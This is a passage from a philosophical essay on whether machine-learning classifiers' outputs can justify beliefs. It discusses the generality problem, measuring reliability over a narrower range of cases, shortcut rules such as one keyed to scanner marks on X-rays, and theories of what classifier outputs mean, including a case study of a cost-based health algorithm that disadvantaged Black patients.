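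The same problem arises for a classifier's output. Suppose the M rule outputs "sick" for a patient in the training pool whose X-ray shows both the mark and the sign in the lungs, and the patient's doctor believes it. We can accurately describe what the doctor did in three ways. She believed an AI system, and some AI systems are excellent while others are useless. She believed the M rule's output for a patient in the training pool, where the rule is right 95% of the time. She believed the M rule's output for an image on which the mark and the sign agree, and such outputs are right 99% of the time.

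Reliability can be measured over too narrow or too broad a kind of case. A kind that contains only one output is 100% reliable if that output is true and 0% reliable if it is false. A kind as broad as "believing a computer" puts well-founded beliefs together with foolish ones. Conee and Feldman add that the choice of kind must follow from a general principle. Otherwise a reliabilist could decide case by case whether a belief seems justified, then pick whichever kind gives that answer.

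They use the example of Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms, to show what is wrong with very narrow kinds of process. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine. Only elm leaves have that many notches, so the process that leads from exactly this appearance to the belief "it's an elm" never goes wrong. If that were the relevant kind, Jones's belief would be justified, although his method is nonsense. His answer is even causally grounded, because the tree's being an elm explains the notches. A network could be in a similar position if it had learned one feature that works and many that don't.

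Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that anyone, reliabilist or not, faces this problem when she justifies a belief by her knowledge that she reached it in a highly reliable way. A doctor who cites a program's track record, for example, has to decide which record applies to her patient.

### Classifying processes by evidence or by statistics

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant kind of process is believing a certain thing on the basis of certain evidence. For the doctor, this is believing that a patient is sick because the program's output is "sick". On this view, extra information can matter because it changes her evidence and therefore the process. She might also learn, for example, that the image came from a scanner the developers never tested.

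But many users have no evidence except the output, as Buijsman (2023) points out in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*. Their evidence is the same whether the image is typical or very unusual, so Comesaña's proposal puts both cases in the same kind. Other accounts that look at the believer's thinking give similar results. Jack Lyons classifies a process by the believer's mental steps, which don't vary with an image she never sees. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson appeal to the descriptions people naturally use, and most people would probably say only that she believed the computer. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) treats the generality problem as partly empirical, since it depends on how often people agree in their judgements of reliability.

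James Beebe (2004) instead lets statistics determine the kind. He starts with processes that solve the same problem by the same procedure in the same type of cognitive system. Call this kind T. He then divides T by any factor F that changes how often it produces true beliefs:

P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

Good light affects how reliable eyesight is, and the day of the week presumably doesn't. The relevant kind of case is the broadest one that includes the case in question and within which no further factor affects reliability. This seems promising for classifiers because it would separate the M rule's use in the training pool from its use at a hospital that assigns scanners at random, but wouldn't separate cases by the colour of the doctor's shoes.

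Dutant and Olsson (2013) prove in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that Beebe's procedure doesn't work. Suppose it selects kind T for a true belief. Let T+ be the members of T that produced true beliefs, so that P(true | T+) = 1. If T's reliability were less than 1, belonging to T+ would change the probability of a true belief, and T would need further division. But the procedure selects only kinds that need no further division, so T's reliability must be 1. The same argument, applied to the members that produced false beliefs, shows that the kind selected for a false belief has a reliability of 0.

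So either the procedure selects no kind, or it makes reliability the same as truth. In the second case, if a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 cases right, the procedure would separate those outputs from the other 500 and count each of the 9,500 as perfectly reliable, so a lucky guess would be justified simply because it was right.

Dutant and Olsson consider several repairs. Ignoring small differences in reliability doesn't help, because the classifier's overall record and its record on the 500 errors differ by 95 percentage points. Another repair, which they take from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is to exclude factors that one can identify only by looking at the result. This rules out T+ but leaves other factors that are nearly as bad. They imagine a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is poor, but it does well near maples, and being near a maple is not a fact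 about whether his belief is true. Similarly, a program that calls everyone sick does very well on patients whose blood tests later come back positive.

The procedure can also lead to two different classes for the same case. Suppose a program errs only on blurred images of children, and we ask about a sharp image of an adult. Someone who divides the cases by sharpness first will stop at "sharp images", while someone who divides them by age first will stop at "images of adults". The choice makes no difference here because the program is always right in both classes, so the collapse into truth is the more serious objection.

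Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, tries to save Beebe's approach by allowing a division only if it changes the problem, the procedure or the type of system. This blocks T+, because a program's true and false outputs come from the same procedure applied to the same problem. But it also seems to block divisions that reliabilists want, such as between good and bad light. Kampa answers that inputs partly define a problem, so different conditions can present different problems. For a classifier, someone would then have to say how different two images must be to count as different problems, which is much the same difficulty as before.

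### Why the range should be narrower

Buijsman accepts a broad kind of process, such as believing whatever a given classifier outputs, and asks which of its cases should count towards its reliability. Many reliabilists count all of them. He argues against this as follows:

1. Someone who simply believes a classifier's outputs uses the same process whatever the input.
2. Over all possible inputs, that process is unreliable.
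3. Some beliefs that people form in this way are justified.
4. So, if justification depends on reliability, people must measure reliability over a narrower range of inputs.

In support of the second step, he notes that many possible images are meaningless static, and most classifiers cannot output "I don't know". They can misclassify even realistic photographs, such as those of vehicles in unusual positions. The world also changes. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks, and programs that had predicted demand well began to fail. Fraud detectors had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, which no longer made sense when so many people were buying it.

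The third step rests on examples of success in a limited domain. A simple model can predict house prices better than people can for the types of house it was trained on, but worse for other types. It would be odd to conclude from those failures that nobody can ever be justified in believing its predictions.

One objection is that static is irrelevant because nobody gives static to a pneumonia classifier. If each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs, a classifier may be reliable over all its actual uses, and the second step fails. Buijsman's better example is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of programs that classify people's gender from photographs of their faces. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and 65.3% in the worst case, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the gaps between groups were as large as 34.4 percentage points.

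Suppose 90% of the people who use such a program belong to the group with 99% accuracy and the rest to the group with 65.3%. Its overall accuracy would be about 96%, which is correct for the mixture but a poor guide to how likely the program is to be right about someone in the smaller group. The inputs here are ordinary faces, and weighting them by how often they occur hides the lower accuracy for the smaller group.

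Buijsman concludes that the program can justify beliefs about some faces but not others. A user who sees only the output can't tell which kind of face it concerns, so one of her beliefs could be justified and another not, even though they seem exactly alike to her. Reliabilists have always accepted consequences like this. The same consequence gives a hospital or a company a reason to publish separate results for different groups.

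The range of cases can also be too narrow. Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them, which produces the right answer for 2 × 2. If that were the only case that counted, the method would be perfectly reliable. Buijsman therefore requires people to choose a range of reasonable size without looking at where the method succeeds.

### Normal circumstances

Peter Graham (2012) had already proposed measuring reliability over a narrower range of cases. He counts only how reliable a process is in normal circumstances, meaning those in which it acquired the function of producing true beliefs. For example, some young birds recognise their parents by a red spot on the beak. In a laboratory, such a bird might mistake a piece of painted cardboard for its parent, but on Graham's account this mistake doesn't count against a process that works well in the nest.

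Graham's account covers functions that come from learning as well as from natural selection, so it seems to apply to trained classifiers. Their normal circumstances would be those represented in the training data. Buijsman objects that the data may omit circumstances that are plainly normal. Researchers found that a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. If the training images included no signs with tape on them, the mistake would not count against the classifier's reliability under this reading of "normal", even though the fault lies with the data.

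The M rule strengthens the objection. If its training pool defines normal circumstances, the rule is very reliable in them. Graham's account would then support a shortcut because the developers had collected the data that created it.

A classifier's normal circumstances could also be defined as the ones its designers had in mind, but designers can expect too much or too little of it. Buijsman mentions GPT-3, an early language model that surprised its builders with many of the tasks it could do. It would be strange if users could not be justified in relying on it for those tasks merely because nobody had planned them.

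Using "normal" in its everyday sense, without tying it to training or design, doesn't work either. Nearly all the faces the gender programs misclassified were presumably normal, so the term covers both people for whom the programs worked and people for whom they didn't.

### Similar inputs

Buijsman proposes measuring reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one and outputs with similar content. If a program has classified a white man's face, for instance, its performance on similar faces matters most. Implausible changes to the face, such as adding a third eye, don't count.

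He suggests using a mathematical measure of distance between inputs. One that he cites, from Wachter and colleagues (2017), compares two inputs x and x′ variable by variable:

distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / mₖ

Here xₖ is the value of variable k, and mₖ is that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If mₖ is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income, two loan applicants who differ only by five years in age are as far apart as two who differ only by $10,000 in income.

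Buijsman's requirement resembles safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, but it is less strict. Safety allows no errors in close cases, whereas Buijsman requires only a high proportion of correct answers, probably over a wider range of cases. He also disregards how easily the process could have received a particular input.

Suppose the M rule correctly calls a patient sick. The similar inputs include plausible images of equally sick patients without the mark and of healthy patients with it. The rule is wrong about all of them, so it looks unreliable over this range, and we can see this without investigating the causes of its outputs.

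But the conclusion depends on how much weight each of these images gets. If they are weighted by how often they occur in the training pool, the M rule is still right about 95% of the time. If the scanner varies independently of the patient's health, the rule is right half the time. A measure of distance determines which inputs are close but not how much weight each should get. Someone who defends the M rule can therefore agree with Buijsman about similarity and still insist on weighting images by their frequency in the pool.

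### Reliability that is not an accident

Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental. He is responding to David Henderson and Terence Horgan's example of a district full of fake barn fronts where, by chance, all the yellow buildings, and no others, are real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She is always right in this district, but she doesn't seem justified.

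Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible worlds. Graham thinks this requirement is too strong, since even good perception often works only in a limited environment. He thinks Fortuna's problem is simply luck. Buijsman agrees with Graham and leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability for later work, but suggests that it comes from whatever has adjusted the process to its environment, such as natural selection, learning or training.

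If training is enough to make reliability non-accidental, a classifier can meet the requirement of non-accidental reliability without causal grounding. Training selected the M rule because the mark predicted the disease in the pool, so the rule's success on new images from the same pool is not an accident.

But then it is hard to say what is wrong with Fortuna except that she learned from a single example. If she had seen a thousand buildings in the district, she would have had as much training as many classifiers. Someone who still thinks her success is lucky must object to something besides her training, presumably that nothing connects yellow paint with real barns. If the farmers had painted their barns yellow so that delivery drivers could find them, the paint would be an effect of a building's being a barn, and relying on it would no longer seem lucky. Understood this way, the requirement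 comes close to causal grounding.

Requiring that success not be accidental is still weaker than requiring causal grounding. It is no accident that Temp's broken thermometer is always right, or that the bank's predictions of default come true, but in both cases someone makes the facts fit the output. A reliabilist who rules out only accidental success may also have to approve of the M rule wherever a stable arrangement keeps the mark and the disease together.

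Henderson and Horgan also describe Athena, who has long experience of real barns and then visits the same district, where she mistakes the fake fronts for barns. According to Buijsman, if the district is small, her beliefs about barns remain justified because most of the similar cases lie outside it. If it is large and varied enough to cover the whole range of similar cases, her beliefs are no longer justified, though she is not to blame. The same would apply to a good Covid classifier in a region where SARS had become common.

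### What the outputs mean

A process can be reliable about some things and not others, so similarity between inputs isn't enough to decide which cases its reliability should be measured over. A young bird may be good at spotting its parents and bad at spotting predators in the same light. Buijsman cites Wong and colleagues (2021), who found that image classifiers were good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but particularly bad at recognising screens and printers. A classifier's success with teapots therefore doesn't show how far to believe it when its output is "printer".

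The difference can be large in medical screening. Suppose a program examines 10,000 patients, 2% of whom are sick, and correctly classifies 90% of the sick patients and 95% of the healthy ones.

| | Sick patients | Healthy patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "sick" | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Output "healthy" | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 9,490 of 10,000 patients, so its accuracy is 94.9%. But only 180 of the 670 patients it calls sick are sick, so the output "sick" is right 26.9% of the time, while "healthy" is right 99.8% of the time. A doctor who knew only the overall accuracy would trust "sick" far too much and "healthy" slightly too little.

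As with the Indiana X-rays, a program that always output "healthy" would score higher, at 98%, but be useless. The program in the table helps the doctor even though most of the patients it calls sick are healthy. If she orders further tests for the 670 patients it calls sick, she can find 180 of the 200 who need treatment. Among those it calls healthy, the chance of disease falls from 2% to about 0.2%. How much an output adds depends on how its reliability compares with the base rate, which is the proportion of all patients who are sick.

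Buijsman's way of sorting cases by content differs from this one. For the output "sick", he would include both the patients the program calls sick and those it should have called sick. That adds the 20 missed patients, so the program is right in 180 of 690 cases, or 26.1%. For "healthy", the difference is larger, because adding the 490 false alarms lowers the figure from 99.8% to 94.8%.

Including missed cases makes sense for judging whether a program can detect a disease, but works less well for deciding whether to believe a particular output. Suppose a program outputs "sick" only for the 20 clearest cases and is always right about them. By Buijsman's count it succeeds in 20 of 200 cases, or 10%, but a doctor has excellent reason to believe a "sick" output. The missed patients are a reason to distrust a "healthy" output. It seems better to report how often each output is right and, separately,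 how many cases the program misses.

The 99% figure for white men in the study of gender programs calls for similar caution. It is the share of white men whom a program classified correctly, and a user who sees only the output "man" can't apply it without knowing whether the person is a man. Suppose that, in a group of 100 men and 100 women, a program classifies all the men correctly but only 65 of the women. Its output "woman" is then always right, but it also labels 35 women "man", so that output is right for 100 of 135 people, or 74%.

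Conee and Feldman considered classifying processes by the exact belief they produce, but rejected this because one person can be justified in believing something that another believes for no good reason. Classifying processes this way also has absurd results in mathematics, where a program that printed one true theorem over and over would be perfectly reliable, whatever its method. Buijsman avoids the worst of these results by requiring similar rather than identical contents, which would bring in other theorems, and by also restricting the inputs.

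The choice of population matters even when everyone agrees on the content. If half the patients were sick and the program still classified 90% of the sick and 95% of the healthy correctly, its output "sick" would be right 94.7% of the time. A patient with a fever and a cough might belong to such a population, but she also belongs to the population of everyone screened. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, asks whether machine learning faces it too. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when a system makes predictions about many people at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

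To calculate any of these figures, we have to decide what the outputs mean, sort them by that meaning, and compare each with the relevant fact. If "sick" meant "will fall ill within a year", the same outputs for the same patients would get different scores. If the M rule's two outputs were the names of the hospitals that use each scanner, the rule would be right every time in the training pool.

Measuring reliability doesn't by itself require a theory of what gives outputs their meaning (a theory of content). A teacher can mark a French test without knowing what makes "chien" mean dog. Similarly, once a hospital's staff agree that the output "sick" means the patient has the disease, they can count how often it is right. They don't have to explain why it means this, even though the program may be responding only to the scanner.

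## Whether reliability presupposes a theory of content

In the training pool, the M rule is 95% reliable if its output "sick" means that the patient has the disease, and 100% reliable if it means only that the image carries the scanner's mark. Anyone who reports either figure is therefore assuming something about what the output means.

This suggests an argument that reliabilists have taken something for granted:

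1. A classifier's reliability is the proportion of its outputs that are true.
2. Only something with content can be true or false.
3. So any claim about a classifier's reliability assumes that its outputs have a particular content.
4. So an account of reliability owes an account of what gives the outputs that content.

The content of an output or an internal state is what it represents about the world, and this content determines whether the output is true.

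### From truth to content

Premise 1 follows the usual definition of reliability in terms of true beliefs, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. But the beliefs belong to people. When a doctor reads "sick" and comes to believe that her patient has pneumonia, her belief is about pneumonia even if the classifier's output means nothing. Similarly, a farmer can form mostly true beliefs about rain by watching how low the swallows fly, even though their flight isn't a claim about the weather.

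So a reliabilist could count the doctor's true beliefs and ignore what the outputs mean. This is a fair reply, but it makes reliability a property of the doctor's way of reading the outputs. A colleague who read the same outputs as reports about scanners would have a different record of true beliefs. Computational reliabilists, who call the algorithm itself reliable, still need something like premise 1.

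Computers calculate accuracy by comparing symbols. If the program prints 1 and the label is 1, the software counts a match without checking whether either is true. An engineer might therefore object that a test does nothing more than this, but hospitals care about the match only because a label of 1 records that somebody has pneumonia. Without that meaning, the test would show only that one column of digits resembles another.

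Premise 2 is plausible because many things are informative without being true or false. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Defining reliability by information instead of truth would ignore how often a classifier is right. Suppose a programmer swaps the M rule's outputs, so that it prints "healthy" for marked images and "sick" for the rest. The new program's outputs carry exactly as much information as the old one's, and anyone who knew about the swap could learn just as much from them. But the old program classifies 95% of patients correctly, and the new one only 5%.

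*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people who wear glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. They reach left for things on their right, although their visual states depend on the positions of objects as closely as anyone else's. A definition of reliability has to specify when a state is mistaken, and we therefore can't determine that just by measuring how much information the state carries.

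If premises 1 and 2 are right, step 3 follows. Step 4 is the weak one, because people can assume a content without having to give a theory of it, as the teacher does when marking a French test. A hospital that reports a classifier's reliability need only say which content it assumes and why it chose that content over others that would have given a different figure. It may be reason enough that the hospital programmed the screen to display "sick".

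A stronger claim, that a classifier has a certain reliability however people read its outputs, requires a theory of content. Its defenders can't appeal to the word on the screen to establish what an output means, because that word's meaning depends on how people read it. Whether they can defend the claim depends on what the available theories imply about classifiers like the M rule.

### What people intend

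On the simplest view, outputs mean what people intend them to mean. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) is mainly about how brain states get their content, but Shea accepts that a database may represent whatever its programmer intends. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call this kind of meaning extrinsic because it depends on human interpreters.

Intentions settle whether the M rule's output means "sick" or "marked", since nobody built the rule to report marks. But people can have different intentions for the same classifier. In the pneumonia study, most labels recorded whether a radiologist's report had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A developer who knows this may intend a positive output to mean that a radiologist would mention pneumonia, while a doctor takes it to mean that the patient has pneumonia. The classifier then has two reliabilities,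 which is harmless as long as each figure is reported with the meaning it assumes. A company could raise the M rule's reliability from 95% to 100% by changing the word on the screen from "sick" to "marked". This would be honest, but doctors would have no use for the result.

Intentions can't explain all content, because they have content themselves, so Shea sets them aside when he turns to the brain. For software, a more important limitation is that people have no intentions about most of what happens inside a network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the score represents her creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. Then she points to the number 13,483, which one neuron in the middle of the network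 has produced, and asks what that means. The bank insists that it doesn't mean anything by itself, which is true if content comes only from intentions.

### What the outputs carry information about

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. On his definition, as reported in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024), a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. The M rule's output "sick" therefore carries the information that the image is marked, but not that the patient is sick, which is only 95% probable. The S rule, which follows a sign in the lungs, does no better. Its output "sick" carries the information that the sign is present, but not that the patient is sick, which is only 90% probable.

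Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability:

P(patient is sick | output "sick") > P(patient is sick)

By this standard, the M rule's output carries information about the disease, whose probability rises from 50% to 95%, and about the mark, whose probability rises from 50% to 100%. It also carries information about which hospital the patient attended and which scanner she used. Because the output carries information in this weaker sense about so many things, such information can't determine what the output means.

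Jerry Fodor turned this into a general objection to theories that explain content by correlation or causation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog. A horse in poor light sometimes produces the same state. We want to say the person has mistaken a horse for a dog, but the state correlates even better with "dog or horse in poor light" than with "dog". If the state means "dog or horse in poor light", she hasn't made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

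The M rule has the same problem. The table shows how often the rule is right on three readings, in the training pool and at a hospital that assigns scanners at random. These rates hold if "healthy" means the opposite of "sick" on each reading and half of that hospital's images carry the mark.

| Meaning of "sick" | Training pool | Random scanners |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has the disease | 95% | 50% |
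| The image is marked | 100% | 100% |
| The patient has the disease or the image is marked | 97.5% | 75% |

On the disjunctive reading, every output of "sick" is true, and the M rule is wrong only about the 25 patients in every 1,000 in the pool who are sick but have no mark. If outputs meant whatever they matched best, the M rule's output of "sick" would mean "marked", and nearly every classifier would be almost perfectly reliable about something, so reliability would be no achievement.

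Dretske's own answer is that a state represents whatever it carried information about when the system finished learning to use it, and that the state can be false afterwards. Wu objects that this assumes much of what it should explain, because a system must already be suitably organised to acquire the function of responding to something. For a trained classifier, the proposal at least gives a clear date at which content is fixed, since learning ends when the developers stop adjusting the parameters.

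It still doesn't give the result most people would want. At the end of training, the M rule carries information, in Dretske's strict sense, about marks and not about disease. In the Covid study, the source of an image completely determined its label. If a network had fitted those training images perfectly, its outputs at the end of training would have carried information about the label and the source equally well.

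Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Horses produce the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still produce it if horses stopped. This supports the view that the M rule's output "sick" means "marked". Sick patients get that output only because marked images do, and marked images would still get it if someone randomised the scanners. But by the same reasoning, the S rule's output means that the image shows a cloudy patch, since the rule would still respond to cloudy patches if pneumonia stopped causing them. On this theory, the outputs of both rules are about images rather than disease.

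The same difficulty arises in a debate about large models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as models improve, their internal states tend to arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar patterns, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar patterns don't show what the states represent. Two networks trained on the same X-rays might arrange them alike because both respond to scanner marks. Gröger and colleagues later found that much of the similarity disappeared once they corrected for chance similarity, which can be greater in larger models.

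### What the outputs are for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan developed from 1984, explain content by function. The standard example is a cell in a frog's eye that fires when a small dark object moves past, after which the frog shoots out its tongue. In the frog's pond, most such objects are flies. On Millikan's view, the firing represents food, because snapping helped earlier frogs survive by catching food. Karen Neander instead ties content to what the animal's senses can discriminate, so the firing represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has misrepresented it on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

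Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training language models is enough like natural selection to satisfy theories of this kind. If the same is true of classifiers, Millikan's approach suggests that the M rule's output means "sick", while Neander's suggests that it means "marked". The rule would then be 95% reliable in the pool on Millikan's approach and 100% reliable on Neander's.

Shea raises an objection to Neander that applies here too. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't food. It snaps at them and goes hungry. If its states mean only "small dark thing", they are still true, so they can't explain why the toad is doing badly. Similarly, if "sick" means "marked", the M rule is as accurate at a new hospital as it was at the old one, even while sick patients go home untreated.

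The comparison with the frog isn't exact, since a fly is itself a small dark thing, whereas the disease has no effect on the mark. A closer parallel is Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus, imaginary animals that like the red of the setting sun. They climb hills at dusk to see it, which keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski argues that a kimu's state can't be about snorfs because kimus have no causal sensitivity to them. Shea thinks that if kimus are simple enough, the state does represent the snorf-free direction. On his view, a state can be about something that plays no part in causing it, so the M rule's output could be about a disease that doesn't influence it.

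Teleosemantics has a well-known difficulty with things that have no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact duplicate of a human being. This Swampman behaves just as we do. But evolution didn't shape his states and he hasn't learned anything, so on classical teleosemantic theories none of his states has content.

A program could have a similar origin if a random number generator happened to produce a copy of the M rule. A held-out test would give the copy the same score of about 95%, with the same margin of error. If the copy's outputs had no content because it had no history, then by premises 1 and 2 it would have no reliability for the test to measure. But the test clearly measures something. The natural explanation is that the testers supply the content when they compare the output "sick" with a diagnosis. This counts against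 the idea that measuring reliability requires a theory of what outputs mean independently of people.

Shea accepts that an accidental duplicate of a simple system would have no content at first, and argues that this is less strange than it sounds. He compares two such machines, one that catches passing objects and another that always lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Neither machine has a history that makes catching an object a success or missing it a failure. Once the machines have learned from feedback, their outcomes can count as successes and failures, and their states can acquire content. An accidental program with fixed parameters would never learn, so its states could acquire content only after someone adopted it for a purpose.

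### Whether training can fix content

Landau and Keren think Shea's account suits artificial systems because learning can give a state its function without evolution. Shea calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of conditions, and if natural selection, learning or the survival of an organism has stabilised it. Deliberate design can take the place of this stabilisation. A state can then have content by correlating with a condition that directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

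In a reply to critics of his book, Shea illustrates what he means by "directly" with the example of a rat in a maze. The rat sets off from a certain place and finds food, and learning reinforces the behaviour. One of its brain cells is firing at the time. The firing correlates with the rat's location, and also with a black dot on the floor there. The route leads to food because of the location. The dot explains the rat's success only if we add that the dot makes it likely that the rat is in that location. The cell therefore represents the location.

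This test seems to favour "sick" over "marked" when applied to the M rule. During training, the error for an image is low because the program outputs "sick" and the label is also "sick". The image's mark explains the low error only if we add that most marked patients are sick, so the mark plays the same part as the dot.

But the disease isn't quite like the rat's location. The error is low because the output matches the label, and the disease explains this only if we add that the labels follow the disease. Strictly applied, Shea's test seems to imply that the output means "someone would label this patient sick". A held-out test also measures agreement with the labels. If labellers often miss early pneumonia, a network that misses it too has done what its training rewarded. Shea allows design and learning to give a system different functions, so someone who prefers "sick" can appeal to the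 developers' aim of detecting disease, but the content would then depend on intentions again.

Shea also requires that a correlation hold throughout some region for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates dangerous bacteria on meat and also happens to indicate a toxin in leaves. A person who learned from bad meat to avoid leaves of that shade would be right by accident. If one hospital really does treat sicker patients, the mark and the disease may well be correlated for a single reason, and then the correlation will hold for the next patient too. It is less clear that a correlation counts if researchers created it by collecting images of sick and healthy patients from different websites.

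The M rule also has difficulty meeting the robustness requirement. It produces correct diagnoses only while patients and scanners stay arranged as they were in the pool, so correct diagnosis is hardly a robust outcome. The S rule does better because it still works when the scanners change. Shea treats robustness as a matter of degree, so this doesn't settle what the M rule's outputs mean, but the case that outputs are about disease is stronger for the S rule.

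Even a complete record of the training may not show whether a network's output of 1 means "sick" or "marked". Suppose every sick patient in a pool has the mark and no healthy patient does. One team wants to detect disease, so it labels sick patients' images 1 and the rest 0. Another wants to sort images by scanner, so it labels marked images 1 and the rest 0. The teams give the same images the same labels, so if they start from the same random values, they will train identical networks. But at a hospital that assigns scanners at random, one team's network will be right half the time and the other's will always be right. The difference lies in why each team chose its labels, which the record of images, labels and adjustments doesn't include.

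### Where the labels came from

Cappelen and Dever's theory takes the origin of the labels into account. As externalists, they think content depends on a system's relations to the world outside it. One of their models is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which "Aristotle" refers to a certain man because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. A person can refer to him by that name even if most of her beliefs about him are false. Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, and that philosophers have to make them more abstract before applying them to AI.

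SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor. With different training data, the same network might have learned to identify people's political affiliation or favourite films. On an account like Kripke's, SmartCredit's output is about credit because of its training history. By the same reasoning, the outputs of the two teams' identical programs differ in meaning. Likewise, because the M rule's labels lead back to diagnoses, its "sick" means that the patient is sick.

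This lets us say that the M rule is wrong about patients at a new hospital, but it also means that content reveals little about how a classifier works. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes several ways a network could distinguish sweaters from shoes. It might use their defining shapes, likely cues such as shoelaces, textures that people don't notice, or background colours that happen to go with shoes in one dataset. If the labels' history fixes the content, the output can mean "shoe" whichever of these the network uses.

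A score's history can also lead back to more than one thing. SmartCredit's labels came from assessors who were trying to judge creditworthiness. Suppose they gave low scores to people from certain districts who repaid their loans. Copying this prejudice is a mistake if a score such as Lucie's 550 represents creditworthiness, but it makes SmartCredit more accurate if the score represents what an assessor would have given her.

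Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring whichever theory of content gives interpreters the most knowledge. For the M rule, this principle could give a poor result. Interpreters who read the rule's outputs as reports of marks gain knowledge every time, but about something of no interest. If they read the outputs as reports of disease, they are right 95% of the time in the pool, but they never gain knowledge if Vandenburgh is right about shortcuts. The principle would have to consider what interpreters want to know, as well as how much knowledge they gain.

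### Labels or tracking

These theories pose a dilemma for reliabilists. If a classifier's content comes from the labels people assign, anyone can measure its reliability without a theory of mental content, but the measurement doesn't show what the classifier responds to. If content comes from what the classifier tracks, we must find out what it responds to before we can measure its reliability. That is a question about causes, so causal structure would already be part of reliability, and reliabilists couldn't offer reliability as an alternative to it.

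The choice is less damaging than it looks. A figure based on labels doesn't depend on how the classifier works, but reliabilists regard this as the great advantage of a held-out test. And if content comes from tracking, their critics still can't show that the M rule is unreliable. The rule tracks marks, so it would be perfectly reliable about marks. The causal facts would determine what it was reliable about without making it any less reliable.

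The historical theories don't fit either option neatly. On Shea's account or Cappelen and Dever's, the M rule's output may mean "sick" even though the disease has no influence on it. Both accounts rely on causal facts about why training went as it did or where the labels came from, but neither requires a causal route from the patient's lungs to the output. A reliabilist could accept either account and still think the M rule trustworthy for patients from its training pool.

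She could also say that a classifier is like a thermometer, which needs only a scale that we assign. A column of mercury doesn't represent anything until its maker marks numbers on the glass, and then anyone can check how often the readings are right. Some philosophers take a similar view of the brain. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses interpretation functions, which map a system's states to contents. As Shea describes Egan's position, the computations are objective but their representational content is only a "pragmatic gloss". If this view of content is acceptable for brains, it is hard to object to it for X-ray software.

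This is a good answer to step 4, but a thermometer must respond to the temperature as well as have a scale. A calendar printed with the average temperature for each date has a scale but doesn't respond to the temperature, just as the smoke alarm that sounds at seven every evening doesn't respond to smoke.

A thermometer maker has to set the scale using melting ice and boiling water, much as developers fit a classifier to labelled examples. If her ice were salty and she later checked the thermometer in the same ice, it would pass despite its wrong readings. A classifier can likewise pass every test against its labels even if the labels don't measure what its users care about.

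### When the labels measure the wrong thing

Many American hospitals have used commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used program. Hospitals took its score to measure how much help a patient was likely to need, but its developers had trained it to predict how much the patient's care would cost. Costs seem a sensible substitute, since sick people generally need more treatment, which costs money.

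The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatically identifying patients for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that choosing patients by their health would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

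The program predicted costs fairly reliably but measured health need much less reliably, and its errors in measuring need mainly affected one group. Psychologists would say that the labels lacked construct validity, meaning that they didn't measure what they were supposed to. As with the labels in the pneumonia study, more test cases wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The thermometer reply is therefore incomplete. People can assign any meaning to a score, but if they assign "health need" and then test the score against costs, the test doesn't measure how reliably the score indicates health need. A hospital has to know whether its labels measure what the term on the screen refers to.

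Causal grounding wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Illness leads to treatment, which leads to costs, so the program may well have predicted costs from their real causes rather than from something like a scanner's mark. Causal grounding connects an output to a target property, and here the developers had chosen the wrong target. Those who demand grounding therefore have to say what an output is supposed to be about, just as reliabilists do.

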